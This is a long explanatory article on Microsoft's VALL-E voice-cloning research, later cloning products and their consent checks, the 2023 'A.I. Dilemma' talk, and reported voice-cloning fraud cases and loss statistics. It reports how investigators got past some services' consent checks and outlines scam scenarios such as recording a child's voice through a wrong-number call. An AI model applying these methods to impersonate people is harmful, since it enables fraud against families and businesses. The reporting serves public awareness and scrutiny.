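# Microsoft's VALL-E and the 2023 warning about voice-cloning fraud

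## What the VALL-E paper showed, and who could use such a system

Voice cloning means using a machine to produce new speech that sounds like a particular person. Ordinary text-to-speech software reads typed words aloud in one of a few stock voices, and adding a voice used to take hours of clean studio recordings. A zero-shot text-to-speech system needs only a short recording, called the voice sample, of someone who wasn't in its training data. It can then speak any text in that person's voice without retraining.

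In January 2023, Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft published *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, which described VALL-E, a voice-cloning system they had built that needed a three-second sample of a person's speech. That March, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used three-second cloning as a warning in their talk "The A.I. Dilemma". The experiments behind the three-second figure were small and fairly undemanding. Microsoft did not release the model, but other companies were already selling similar systems.

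### From sound to codes and back

Digital audio is a long list of numbers. At the quality VALL-E works with, each second contains 24,000 of them, each with 65,536 possible values, and predicting them one at a time is far too slow. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using EnCodec, an existing neural codec. A neural codec is a trained network that compresses sound into a sequence of discrete codes and turns the codes back into sound. Engineers developed such codecs to send audio over networks, but they are also useful for cloning because they can reproduce voices that were not in their training data.

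EnCodec cuts sound into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes. Each code is the number of an entry in a table of 1,024 patterns. The first code identifies the pattern nearest to the sound. The second identifies a pattern, from another table, that approximates what the first missed, and each later code does the same for what is still missing. This method is called residual vector quantization. The early codes contain most of what makes a voice recognizable, and the later ones add fine detail.

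At 75 frames per second and eight codes per frame, a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. Each code has 1,024 possible values and so takes ten bits, which brings the sample to 18,000 bits, or 2.25 kilobytes, about the size of a page of plain text. That is all the information VALL-E gets about a stranger's voice. The same three seconds uncompressed would take 144 kilobytes.

Once speech is a string of codes, a model can produce it much as GPT-3 produces text, by predicting what comes next from the sequence so far. VALL-E splits this job between two transformer networks of the same design.

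The first network generates only the first code of each frame. Its input is the phonemes (speech sounds) spoken in the target speaker's sample, followed by those of the text to be read, together with the sample's own first codes. It then adds new codes frame by frame, drawing each at random from the probabilities it has computed. People talk at different speeds, so it is useful that this sequential method doesn't require the utterance's length to be set in advance. The random draws make the same sentence come out a little differently each time, with another pace or another word stressed.

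The second network fills in codes two to eight. It makes seven passes, and in each pass it fills one whole layer, for all frames at once, from the phonemes, the full sample and the layers already finished. With *x* for the phonemes, C̃ for the codes of the sample and *c*<sub>:,j</sub> for the j-th code of every frame, the whole model is

$$p(C \mid x, \tilde{C}) = p(c_{:,1} \mid \tilde{C}_{:,1}, x)\,\prod_{j=2}^{8} p(c_{:,j} \mid c_{:,<j}, x, \tilde{C})$$

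EnCodec's decoder then turns the finished codes into sound.

VALL-E's ability to copy a voice comes from how it was trained. Unlike earlier systems, it has no separate component that extracts a description of the speaker. Wang and colleagues cut audiobooks into stretches of 10 to 20 seconds and trained the first network to predict each code from the ones before it. Each stretch normally has one reader, so the network learned to continue in the same voice. When someone uses the system, the three-second sample serves as the opening of a recording, and the network continues from there. The team tested the sample's importance by withholding it from the first network only. An automatic similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the rate of wrong words did not change.

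VALL-E also relied on far more training data than earlier systems, which had used 600 hours of speech at most. Its data came from LibriLight, a collection of audiobooks with 60,000 hours of English speech by about 7,000 readers. LibriLight has no transcripts, so the team generated them with speech recognition software and accepted that they would contain mistakes.

### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested VALL-E on two sets of recordings, LibriSpeech and VCTK, neither of which included speakers from the training data. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings, much like the training material. VCTK has 108 English speakers with a wide range of accents. The team also tested YourTTS, an earlier zero-shot system, for comparison. Six native speakers scored how closely each clip resembled the target voice, on a scale from 1 to 5. A speaker-verification model also scored similarity,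 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a speech recognizer transcribed the clips so the team could count wrong words.

| Measure | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech: similarity, listeners (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.5 |
| LibriSpeech: similarity, software | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| LibriSpeech: word error rate | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| VCTK: similarity, listeners (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.29 |
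| VCTK: similarity, software, 3-second sample | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.546 |
| VCTK: similarity, software, 5-second sample | 0.377 | 0.423 | 0.591 |
| VCTK: similarity, software, 10-second sample | 0.394 | 0.484 | 0.620 |

VALL-E's most impressive result came from the LibriSpeech listening test, where it closed almost nine tenths of the gap between YourTTS and real speech. The remaining gap was about as large as the margin of error. When software scored the clones, however, they still fell well short of genuine recordings.

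On VCTK, the listeners rated VALL-E only about a fifth of the way from YourTTS to real speech. That comparison is a little unfair to VALL-E, because YourTTS had trained on 49 of the 60 speakers in the listening test. But the gap between VALL-E and real speech, 3.81 against 4.29, doesn't depend on YourTTS. Wang and colleagues attributed it to accents, which the audiobooks covered poorly. A separate panel of twelve listeners found no significant difference in naturalness between the clones and the real VCTK recordings, some of which were noisy. On LibriSpeech, they slightly preferred the real recordings.

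Three seconds was also the shortest sample the team tried on VCTK, and it gave the worst match. The software's score for VALL-E rose from 0.382 to 0.484 as the sample grew to ten seconds. Some of that rise came from the scoring software itself, since the scores for genuine recordings went up too.

The listening tests measured how alike two voices sounded, not whether a clone could deceive anyone. Six people who had never met the speakers compared clips of 40 sentences from one collection and 60 from the other, all of them read aloud. Nobody played a clone to a speaker's relative or over the phone, and it's hard to guess how such a test would have gone. A phone line strips out detail that might give a fake away, and a frightened parent is not listening for artefacts. But a parent knows how their child talks, and VALL-E had learned from recordings of people reading novels.

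Emotion is another gap. Wang and colleagues reported that VALL-E keeps the emotion of the sample, but they offered only demonstration clips, without scores. The page with those clips, Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, lists anger, sleepiness, amusement, disgust and neutral, but not fear. If the emotion comes from the sample, a clone made from three seconds of a cheerful teenager on social media should sound cheerful rather than sobbing.

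The cloned speech also contained unclear, missing and repeated words. The 5.9% error rate overstates this problem because the speech recognizer made mistakes on real speech too, but a listener would have noticed some of the errors. Wang and colleagues traced them to the first network, where nothing forces the codes to follow the order of the text.

A short passage at the end of the paper names two potential misuses, "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker", and proposes a detector for VALL-E's output as a remedy. The demonstration page adds that any real-world version should include a procedure to ensure that the speaker approves the use of their voice.

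### Three seconds, before and after

Wang and colleagues cite two systems from 2018 that had already produced good speech from three-second samples, although only for speakers similar to those in the training data.

Google published a closer precursor, *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022), in September 2022. Its model was also trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and also prompted with three seconds of an unfamiliar voice. The model first generates coarse "semantic" codes, which carry what a person is saying, and then the codes of a neural codec, which carry the voice and the room. From the prompt, it generates both the words and the sound of a possible continuation.

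Borsos and colleagues gave their listeners a harder test than Microsoft did. Ten raters each heard 100 ten-second clips. Half the clips were real throughout, and the other half were synthetic after the first three seconds. The raters knew where any switch would come and had to say whether the rest of the clip was real. They were right in 51.2% of 1,000 judgements, which is statistically no better than chance. A simple classifier got 98.6% right on a similar task, but the team had trained it on the output of this one model, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect speech from other models.

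By the autumn of 2022, AudioLM could already continue speaking in a stranger's voice from a three-second recording, well enough to fool people who were listening for a fake. Its speech sounded plausible, but it couldn't follow a script, so it was of little use to a fraudster. VALL-E added control over the words. In *AudioLM*, a post on Google's research blog, Borsos and Zeghidour (2022) wrote that they had no plans at the time to release the system more broadly.

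In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented Microsoft's successor model and claimed "human parity", meaning that the clones matched or beat genuine recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker's voice. They limited the claim to LibriSpeech and VCTK, the same two collections as before.

VALL-E 2 normally picks each code from among the most likely candidates, which is stable but can leave the program stuck repeating itself. To reduce this stumbling, it checks how often the chosen code has occurred in the last ten steps and, if the code is repeating, draws again at random from the full range. Another change was to handle codes in groups, which shortens the sequence and speeds up the program. On LibriSpeech, with a full sentence as the sample, word errors fell to 1.5%, compared with 3.1% for a retrained VALL-E and 1.6% for the real recordings. The changes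 mostly eliminated dropped words, at least for audiobook sentences.

The similarity results should be read with more caution. In the LibriSpeech listening test, the sample was a whole sentence of four to ten seconds, not three seconds. Listeners scored the clones 4.61 for similarity to the sample and other real recordings of the same speakers 4.13, presumably because the clones copied the sample's room sound and delivery as well as the voice. The test had 40 sentences and wide margins of error.

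On VCTK, Chen and colleagues tested voice samples of three lengths. With three-second samples, the better version of VALL-E 2 scored 4.47, the same as real speech. With five-second samples, the best version scored 4.28 against 4.53 for real speech, and with ten-second samples, 4.26 against 4.74. The clones fell further behind as the samples got longer, the opposite of what one would expect from the software scores. One likely reason is that the raters were comparing each clip with the sample, and a longer sample gave them more to compare. If so, the tie at three seconds partly reflects how little anyone can learn about a voice in that time, and someone who has known the speaker for twenty years is much better placed to judge a clone than these raters were.

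Microsoft called VALL-E 2 purely a research project and said it had no plans to put the model into a product or widen public access to it. Liu repeated the statement in *VALL-E 2*, a post for the company's Asian research lab. The statement applies only to VALL-E 2, not to Microsoft's other work on synthetic voices.

### What anyone could use

Withholding VALL-E did little to keep voice cloning from the public. In January 2023, the month the paper appeared, a start-up called ElevenLabs released a trial version of its own cloning tool. Vice found that within days, users of the internet forum 4chan had apparently used it to make voices resembling Emma Watson and Joe Rogan spout racist material. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) quoted the company admitting to a "crazy weekend".

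According to ForkLog, any registered user could use the ElevenLabs service then, but had to upload more than a minute of speech. When Harris and Raskin gave their talk, VALL-E, which needed three seconds of speech, was not available outside the laboratory, and the best-known tool on open sale had required at least twenty times as much audio only weeks earlier. This difference matters less than it might seem because many people have a minute of speech online, though children are less likely to than podcasters.

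ElevenLabs responded at the start of February. It stopped free users from creating custom voices, promised a tool to detect synthetic audio and said it would ban accounts that people reported for harmful content, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023). A paid account leaves a record that investigators can follow, but it doesn't establish that the person whose voice is on the recording agreed to have it cloned.

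Two years later, that was still the industry's weak point. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, covered Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. The investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. IT Brew (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required them to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to the voice, or to make a similar declaration.

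The other two companies had added a safeguard. Resemble AI required a live recording instead of an uploaded file, but NBC Miami reported that the investigators got around this by playing the recording aloud from a computer. Descript required the speaker to record a specific statement of consent, which is the best of the six designs because an old clip of the person is unlikely to contain the right sentence. But a cloner can generate that sentence with a competitor's product and submit it. One company's strict check achieves little while four lax services are readily available.

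The companies also knew little about their customers. Claburn, covering the same investigation for *The Register*, noted that four of the six opened an account for anyone with a name and an email address. He also reported that Grace Gedye, who wrote the investigation, conceded that open-source cloning software complicates matters. YourTTS, the system that VALL-E beat, was already a free download when Wang and colleagues tested it, and people who run a model on their own computer don't see a consent box. Microsoft could withhold VALL-E, but it had published the method, and much of what others needed to build something better than YourTTS was also available. EnCodec was open-source, the audiobooks came from a public volunteer project, and Microsoft had trained VALL-E on 16 graphics processors of a type already several years old.

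By the summer of 2026, at least one consumer product had come close to the three-second mark. Speechify clones a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds, on a plan advertised at $19 a month, according to the *Draft Complaint* (2026) that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in July. Speechify now shows users a script to read aloud, which appears to be a version of Descript's check. In the group's tests, however, the software never compared the recording with the script, so users could say anything, and they could skip the step by uploading a file. They then reached the usual tick box.

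The testers then typed in the scripts of known scams, including a tearful call asking a grandmother for $5,000 in bail, and the product voiced them all. These are allegations from an organization that wants regulators to act, but a regulator could repeat the tests in an afternoon.

VALL-E and these products turn typed text into speech, which is awkward in a live conversation because the caller has to type each answer while the victim waits. Voice conversion avoids this delay by changing the caller's own speech into another voice as they talk. In April 2026 letters from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cited a September 2025 finding by the security firm NCC Group that people with limited money and technical skill could clone voices in real time.

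Hassan wrote to the heads of ElevenLabs and LOVO to ask how they verify consent. She asked whether ElevenLabs requires a recording made on the spot or the reading of a unique script, and how many users it has banned over scams. She also asked what the company does to enforce its rule against cloning a minor's voice.

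## What "The A.I. Dilemma" predicted

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit known for criticizing social media. Harris is a former Google design ethicist, and Raskin also co-founded a project that uses AI to decode animal communication. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Harris recalled that people inside AI laboratories called them both in January 2023 to warn of a big jump in what the technology could do. They interviewed about a hundred people and turned what they heard into a talk they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The widely known version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), was recorded at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March. The Center put it on YouTube on 5 April, and it has drawn more than three million views.

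In the talk, Harris and Raskin argued that a new technology creates new responsibilities, that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the racers coordinate. They said society had already lost one such race, with social media, and that companies were now rushing generative AI into their products before anyone understood it. They wanted companies to release large language models to the public more slowly, but they did not want research to end. Voice cloning takes up only a few minutes of the hour-long talk.

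### A wrong number and a job application

Raskin told the audience that a technology "really out in the last three months" could listen to three seconds of someone's voice and then continue speaking in that voice. He played a clip that began with a real recording and switched to the computer's continuation. Raskin said that listeners couldn't hear the difference.

Then he described how a criminal might use it. Someone calls your child, records a little of their voice, apologizes for dialling the wrong number and hangs up. The caller then phones you and, in your child's voice, says they are applying for a job and asks for their social security number, which they have forgotten. Americans use that number as an all-purpose identifier, so a thief can do a lot of damage with it.

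The example is clever because so little has to go right. The request fits into a sentence or two the criminal can prepare in advance. The voice can be calm, which suits a clone made from a calm sample. Since nobody is asking for money, the parents have less reason to be suspicious. Raskin didn't explain how the criminal would know which parents belong to which child. About two weeks later, in an interview that Fox News Radio transcribed, Harris told much the same story and added a request to wire money.

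Raskin said that while he and Harris were writing the talk, other people had worked out the same trick and started scamming people "within a week". He was probably referring to a Washington Post report of 5 March 2023 about scam calls in the voices of loved ones, the only item on voice cloning in the video's citation list. The calls must have come before the report, so only the news of them dates from that week.

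Harris extended the point from families to institutions, such as a bank that has to verify who is calling. He compared every such check to a lock on one of society's doors and said "we just unlocked all those locks". Raskin predicted that 2023 would be "the year that all content-based verification breaks", meaning verification that judges who someone is from how they sound or look, without a separate check. He included faces and documents, citing a TikTok filter that gives its user convincing lip fillers and generated state ID cards.

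Finally, Harris imagined the Chinese Communist Party using TikTok to give every American a filter that makes them sound like Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Raskin said that none of it would be illegal, and Harris agreed that "we don't have laws against those things".

### Which system the audience heard

Neither speaker named the system behind the clip or mentioned VALL-E, and they mentioned Microsoft only in connection with ChatGPT and Bing. The talk's citation list includes several research papers, on subjects such as brain scans and language models, but none on speech. That omission is weak evidence, because the list contains an article dated 14 March, so the Center must have completed it after the event. In the radio interview, Harris credited the three-second trick only to "the latest technologies". The reading list for *Synthetic Humanity* (2023), an episode of the pair's podcast Your Undivided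 Attention from three weeks before the talk, doesn't include VALL-E either.

The phrase "the last three months" fits VALL-E better than Google's AudioLM. Microsoft's VALL-E paper was two months old on 9 March. Google had published AudioLM the previous September and written about it on its research blog on 6 October.

The clip fits AudioLM better than VALL-E. Google's blog post included a video that began with a few seconds of real audio, and Borsos and colleagues told viewers that the model generated everything after a gray vertical line. AudioLM also generates its own words, so one would expect it to produce sentences that sound grammatical but turn into nonsense. VALL-E reads out the text it receives. On its demonstration page, Microsoft listed the prescribed sentences and provided the voice sample and the cloned speech as separate recordings. Raskin's description of a computer "auto-completing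 the voice" is also closer to what AudioLM does.

Raskin most likely played one of Google's clips and dated it by the more recent news about Microsoft. This inference rests on the wording and the layout of the demonstration, and a similar video from a third system would also fit that evidence.

If the inference is right, the audience heard AudioLM and worried about what VALL-E could do. AudioLM couldn't follow a script, so nobody could have used it to ask for a social security number. VALL-E could have been used that way, but the public had access to neither system.

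### The same worry in January 2020

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, held a public workshop on voice cloning on 28 January 2020, more than three years before the talk. *You Don't Say* (2020), the event's page, described two kinds of fraud that cloning might make harder to spot. In the grandparent scam, a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble and asks an elderly person for cash. In the other, a caller poses as an employee's boss and orders the employee to wire money to a vendor. An FTC blog post for businesses gave the example of a familiar voice telling Grandpa about a stay in hospital. The agency also saw benefits, chiefly for people who have lost the ability to speak.

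The short sample was not new either. According to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, the agency spoke in 2020 of "a near-perfect voice clone with less than a five-second recording". Three years later, Harris told his audience that people knew about deepfakes but not that three seconds was now enough.

The FTC probably overstated how good voice clones were, though. YourTTS came out after the workshop, and listeners in Microsoft's tests still rated its clones well below real speech. By March 2023, the best clones had come much closer to the agency's description, and anyone could buy a fairly good one from ElevenLabs.

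At the workshop, Mona Sedky of the Justice Department gave a different reason for criminals to want the technology. She said they don't like communicating with their victims because they "leave fingerprints" when they do. A synthetic voice would help them hide their identity even if it didn't sound like anyone in particular. VentureBeat reported that another participant, Patel, called awareness one of the biggest safeguards. If so, a warning that millions of people watch makes the crime it describes a little harder to commit.

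The engineers had also acknowledged the risk. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 302*, a newsletter about AI research, quoted the AudioLM team's concern that people could use their model for "spoofing biometric identification" or to impersonate a particular speaker. In their talk, Harris and Raskin quoted Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, on how fast the field was moving.

### Four claims to test

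The voice passage mixes predictions with statements about the present. It comes down to four claims:

1. Criminals will clone the voices of people's relatives from a few seconds of audio and use them to deceive families.
2. Voice checks at banks will fail.
3. By the end of 2023, recognizing a voice will no longer work as proof of who is speaking.
4. The law does not cover this kind of imitation.

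The claim about relatives is hard to check. The victim of a scam call usually has no recording of it, so it's difficult to establish afterwards whether the voice was a clone, an actor or a stranger crying on a bad line. Official statistics don't help much, since as late as March 2025 the FTC had no specific data on voice-cloning scams, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Even a confirmed case might support only part of the claim. If a scammer cloned a teenager's voice from ten minutes of online video, that would show that the crime happens, but not that three seconds of audio is enough to commit it.

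Harris's remark about banks could refer to a clerk who takes a caller's word for who they are, or to voice authentication, an automated check that compares a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint. Cloning a customer's voice adds little when the clerk has never heard that customer, so the remark is meaningful only if it refers to voice authentication.

Raskin's claim about 2023 is the boldest of the four, since he said "all", gave a deadline and added that such verification "just does not work". But "breaks" could mean that fraudsters can defeat the verification, even if they rarely do, or that people stop relying on it. The first could have come true in 2023 while families and banks carried on as before. Harris's image of unlocked doors suggests the first meaning, but a listener could easily have expected the second.

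Raskin's remark about legality concerned political voice filters and does not apply to scam calls. Getting money from someone by pretending to be their daughter is fraud, whatever produces the voice. He pointed to a gap in the rules on imitation itself, and US regulators later closed part of that gap by outlawing AI voices in scam robocalls.

### The trend and the first example

Harris expected some of the audience to find the example underwhelming. He told them not to ask whether they were scared of it yet, and cited the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's advice to skate to where the puck is going to be. He said that on an exponential curve, you have to skate much further ahead than you think.

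Raskin had given a good argument for this earlier in the talk. He explained that speech synthesis, image generation and other branches of machine learning used to be separate fields with separate textbooks. After the invention of the transformer in 2017, researchers could treat almost anything as a language, so an advance in one field quickly became an advance in the others. AudioLM and VALL-E both fit that account, since each applies the methods of text models to codes for sound. In January, VALL-E dropped words and handled accents badly, but these flaws were weak grounds for dismissing the warning because the technology was still improving, as VALL-E 2 showed the following year.

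Harris and Raskin also responded to the argument that the best systems were kept inside laboratories. They pointed out that Facebook had just released a language model to researchers who applied through a form, and within days someone had leaked it to 4chan. A company that withholds a model may not be able to do so for long, and its decision doesn't stop anybody else from releasing one.

The argument that growth would be "exponential" is weaker. The speakers showed no measurements for voice cloning, and it isn't obvious which quantity was supposed to keep growing. Quality can't keep improving once listeners can't tell a clone from the real person. Price, ease of use and the number of calls can keep changing long after that, but they depend on businesses and criminals as much as on research. The advice to look past the present example also makes the forecast hard to refute, since a disappointing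 year can always count as an early point on the curve. Raskin's deadline is useful because it gives a date by which to check the forecast.

A sceptic could accept the whole trend and still object that a laboratory result doesn't show what criminals need or will use. VALL-E was far from being a criminal's tool. Even LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman, who got to try it on his own audiobook, called it "purely a research project". He sent in the text and a few podcasts of his voice, which is far more than three seconds of audio.

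Criminals also had a method that worked. The FTC wrote in 2020 that numerous people "already fall prey" to grandparent scams, and those scammers mostly had no cloned voices. They relied on a story, a sense of urgency and a victim who wanted to help. If that is enough, cloning is extra effort for an uncertain gain. *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams*, a 2023 podcast from AARP, the American organization for older people, argued the opposite. It said that the scams are old, but cloning has become so cheap and easy that criminals can make them far more convincing. The disagreement depended on how many more people would fall for a familiar voice than for a stranger's. The evidence at the time consisted of scattered anecdotes, and neither the VALL-E paper nor the talk gave a figure.

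### What the speakers have said since

Both men have kept to the broader argument. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin repeated one of the talk's best-known lines, that nuclear weapons don't build better nuclear weapons but AI builds better AI. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris listed "no one knows what's true" among the harms of the race between AI companies, along with rising energy prices and lost jobs. Asked about the dangers of AI in March 2026, he mentioned concentrated wealth, surveillance, sexual images made without consent and systems that escape control, but not voice scams.

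In an April 2026 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris said the talk had tried to show that people could predict where AI was heading from the incentives of the companies building it. He also said of the pair's earlier warnings about social media that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened", but immediately added that they had been right about the direction and couldn't have predicted all of it. Neither man returned to the 2023 deadline in these remarks.

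Harris came closest to reviewing the voice prediction in November 2025, on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. In The Singju Post's transcript of the interview, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he recounted that a close friend's mother had called him in alarm two days earlier. She told him that her daughter had just phoned her in tears, saying that someone was holding her hostage and wanted money. Harris immediately suspected an AI scam, but he was worried enough to track his friend down, and found that she was safe. He added that it now takes "less than three seconds" of audio to copy a voice.

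The story closely matches the scenario from the talk, with a ransom in place of the social security number. But Harris gave no evidence that the voice was a clone, and callers were running scams like this before voice cloning worked well. He also said that when you pick up the phone, you generally trust that you are talking to a real person. Harris was still describing this trust as normal almost two years after the date by which Raskin expected it to stop working.

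## Fraud cases and reported losses

Most published cases of voice-cloning fraud, like Harris's story about his friend's mother, depend on what a frightened or hurried person remembers hearing. Accounts of five well-known cases from 2019 to 2025 are reasonably clear about how much money the victims lost. None of them gives the length of the voice sample, and the evidence that a machine produced the voice is often weak.

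### The energy firm

In March 2019, almost four years before VALL-E, the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed was his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the executive recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice.

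The criminals phoned twice more, first to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money and then, later that day, to ask for a second payment. The executive was suspicious by then because the reimbursement hadn't arrived and the latest call came from an Austrian number, so he refused.

The claim that the voice was synthetic comes from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. He tried a commercial voice generator on himself and thought the result sounded real. His test showed that such a fraud was possible, but a good mimic would explain the call just as well. The caller also had to hold a conversation, which would have been awkward with the text-to-speech tools of 2019. The police investigation ended without suspects, and Kirsch didn't explain where the criminals might have found a sample of the German executive's voice.

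### Two families

The next case is from the March 2023 Washington Post report that Raskin probably had in mind. It was a distress scam, in which a fraudster poses as a relative or friend in an emergency and asks for money. A man claiming to be a lawyer told Benjamin Perkin's parents, in Canada, that their son had killed an American diplomat in a car crash, and then put "Perkin" on the line. They paid $21,000 in Bitcoin, according to Business Insider's *A couple in Canada were reportedly scammed out of $21,000* (2023), while an account in the AI Incident Database gives the sum as $15,449. The two figures probably describe the same payment, since 21,000 Canadian dollars were worth roughly 15,449 US dollars at the time.

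Perkin, who wasn't on the call, said the voice was "close enough" to convince his parents that they had talked to him, though they later admitted that it had seemed strange. They learned the truth when he phoned that evening to check in. He doesn't know where the criminals got his voice, though he had posted videos about snowmobiling on YouTube.

Jennifer DeStefano's case is better known and even harder to verify. On 20 January 2023, outside a dance studio in Scottsdale, Arizona, she answered a call and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter, Brianna, sobbing. A man then demanded $1 million, later reduced to $50,000, but DeStefano paid nothing. Other mothers at the studio called the police and tried to reach the family, and within minutes Brianna was on another phone, safe in bed.

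Karimi reported for CNN in *‘Mom, these bad men have me’* that the police had not verified whether the caller used AI. DeStefano was certain she had heard her daughter's voice but didn't know how anyone could have obtained it. Brianna had a private TikTok account and a public Instagram account with videos of her ski races. DeStefano also wondered, without evidence, whether somebody had phoned Brianna and recorded her saying hello, which would be similar to the wrong-number call in Raskin's example.

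There are good reasons to doubt that this was a clone. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies deepfakes, told Karimi that as far as he knew, the software of the time couldn't produce the voice of a terrified child, although he wouldn't rule it out. Fake kidnappers had previously used generic recordings of people screaming, and DeStefano said her daughter was "not a screamer."

It's also unclear how AI came into the story. In congressional testimony that AARP broadcast, DeStefano said another mother had told her that emergency services knew of a similar AI scam. In the part of the emergency call that Karimi quoted, the dispatcher called it "a very popular scam" and asked about gift cards, but didn't mention AI.

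### A video meeting and a minister

The biggest of the five losses was at Arup, a British engineering firm. In a case that became public in early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. The worker first suspected phishing, but then joined a video meeting with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that all of them were fake. The worker sent the money in fifteen transfers, according to Ferraro (2026) in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, a statement to the US Senate's committee on aging by a lawyer who advises clients on AI.

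The evidence that the fraudsters used AI is much stronger in this case, since a skilled mimic couldn't also imitate the faces of several colleagues. But because the fraud relied on faces as well as voices, it is a poor test of what a voice can do alone. Neither Arshad nor Ferraro explains where the fraudsters found their recordings or what alerted the company.

In February 2025, callers posing as Italian defence officials asked some of the country's richest people to help pay ransoms for journalists supposedly held in the Middle East. They used what sounded like the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) names Giorgio Armani and Prada's Patrizio Bertelli among the people they contacted.

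Only Massimo Moratti, an oil magnate and former president of the football club Inter Milan, is known to have paid. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. StratNews Global reported that he believed the Bank of Italy would reimburse him. Moratti went to the authorities once he realized it was a fraud, and within about a week investigators had found and frozen nearly all the money in a Dutch account. Sources told ANSA (2025) that investigators were soon looking into two Dutch suspects.

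Crosetto spoke publicly of "my falsified voice", and he would know that he hadn't made the calls. But the caller could have been an impressionist, and the news agencies called the voice AI-generated without explaining how anyone had established this. If the voice was a clone, the criminals could have used far more than three seconds of audio, because a defence minister regularly gives speeches and interviews.

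### Newer cases

The 2026 cases leave the same gaps as these five. In the largest, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment on 5 November accusing three men of using AI to pose as company executives and lawyers, and of taking about $129 million from businesses. The three are awaiting extradition from Europe, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), and prosecutors have not yet proved the charges in court. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that prosecutors wrote of imitating "voices or images" between 2024 and 2026 but didn't name the tools. A trial might show how prosecutors know the voices were synthetic.

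In October, police said that scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). In May, Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, spent five hours following a supposed kidnapper's orders and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Arshad reports that she had heard what sounded like her daughter in a panic. When nobody appeared at the grocery store where the man had promised to release her daughter, Del Mastro called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

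Her case, much like Perkin's and DeStefano's, ended with a conversation with the person being impersonated. The British executive recognized the fraud from a phone number and a missing payment. None of these victims uncovered the fraud by noticing that the voice was artificial.

### What the FBI and the FTC count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime, started tracking mentions of AI in 2025. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* reports 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and $893 million in associated losses. IC3 received about a million complaints in total that year, with losses of $20.9 billion.

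| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | AI-linked losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
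| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The term "AI-linked" covers much more than cloned voices. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of these losses, and the FBI describes scammers who use AI to write thousands of different chat messages or to make videos of celebrities appearing to recommend a scheme. Some of those videos contain cloned voices, but a viewer of a fake endorsement is in a very different position from a parent who answers the phone and hears what sounds like their child.

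Frauds like the one against the energy firm count as business email compromise, a category that now includes fake instructions by phone. The AI-linked losses reported in that category look low. If the New York charges are true, one group took more than four times the total AI-linked losses that businesses reported to IC3 in 2025, though it did so over a longer period and some of the victims may have been outside the United States.

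The FBI writes that victims of distress scams "claimed losses over $5 million in 2025", about 0.02% of all reported losses. It is unclear whether this sum covers only AI-linked scams. The sentence is in the chapter on AI and follows a description of cloned voices, which suggests that the FBI counted only those scams. But the FBI specifies a link to AI when it gives the losses for romance, investment and other frauds in the same chapter, and it doesn't do so here. The $5 million could therefore be the total for all distress scams, with or without AI.

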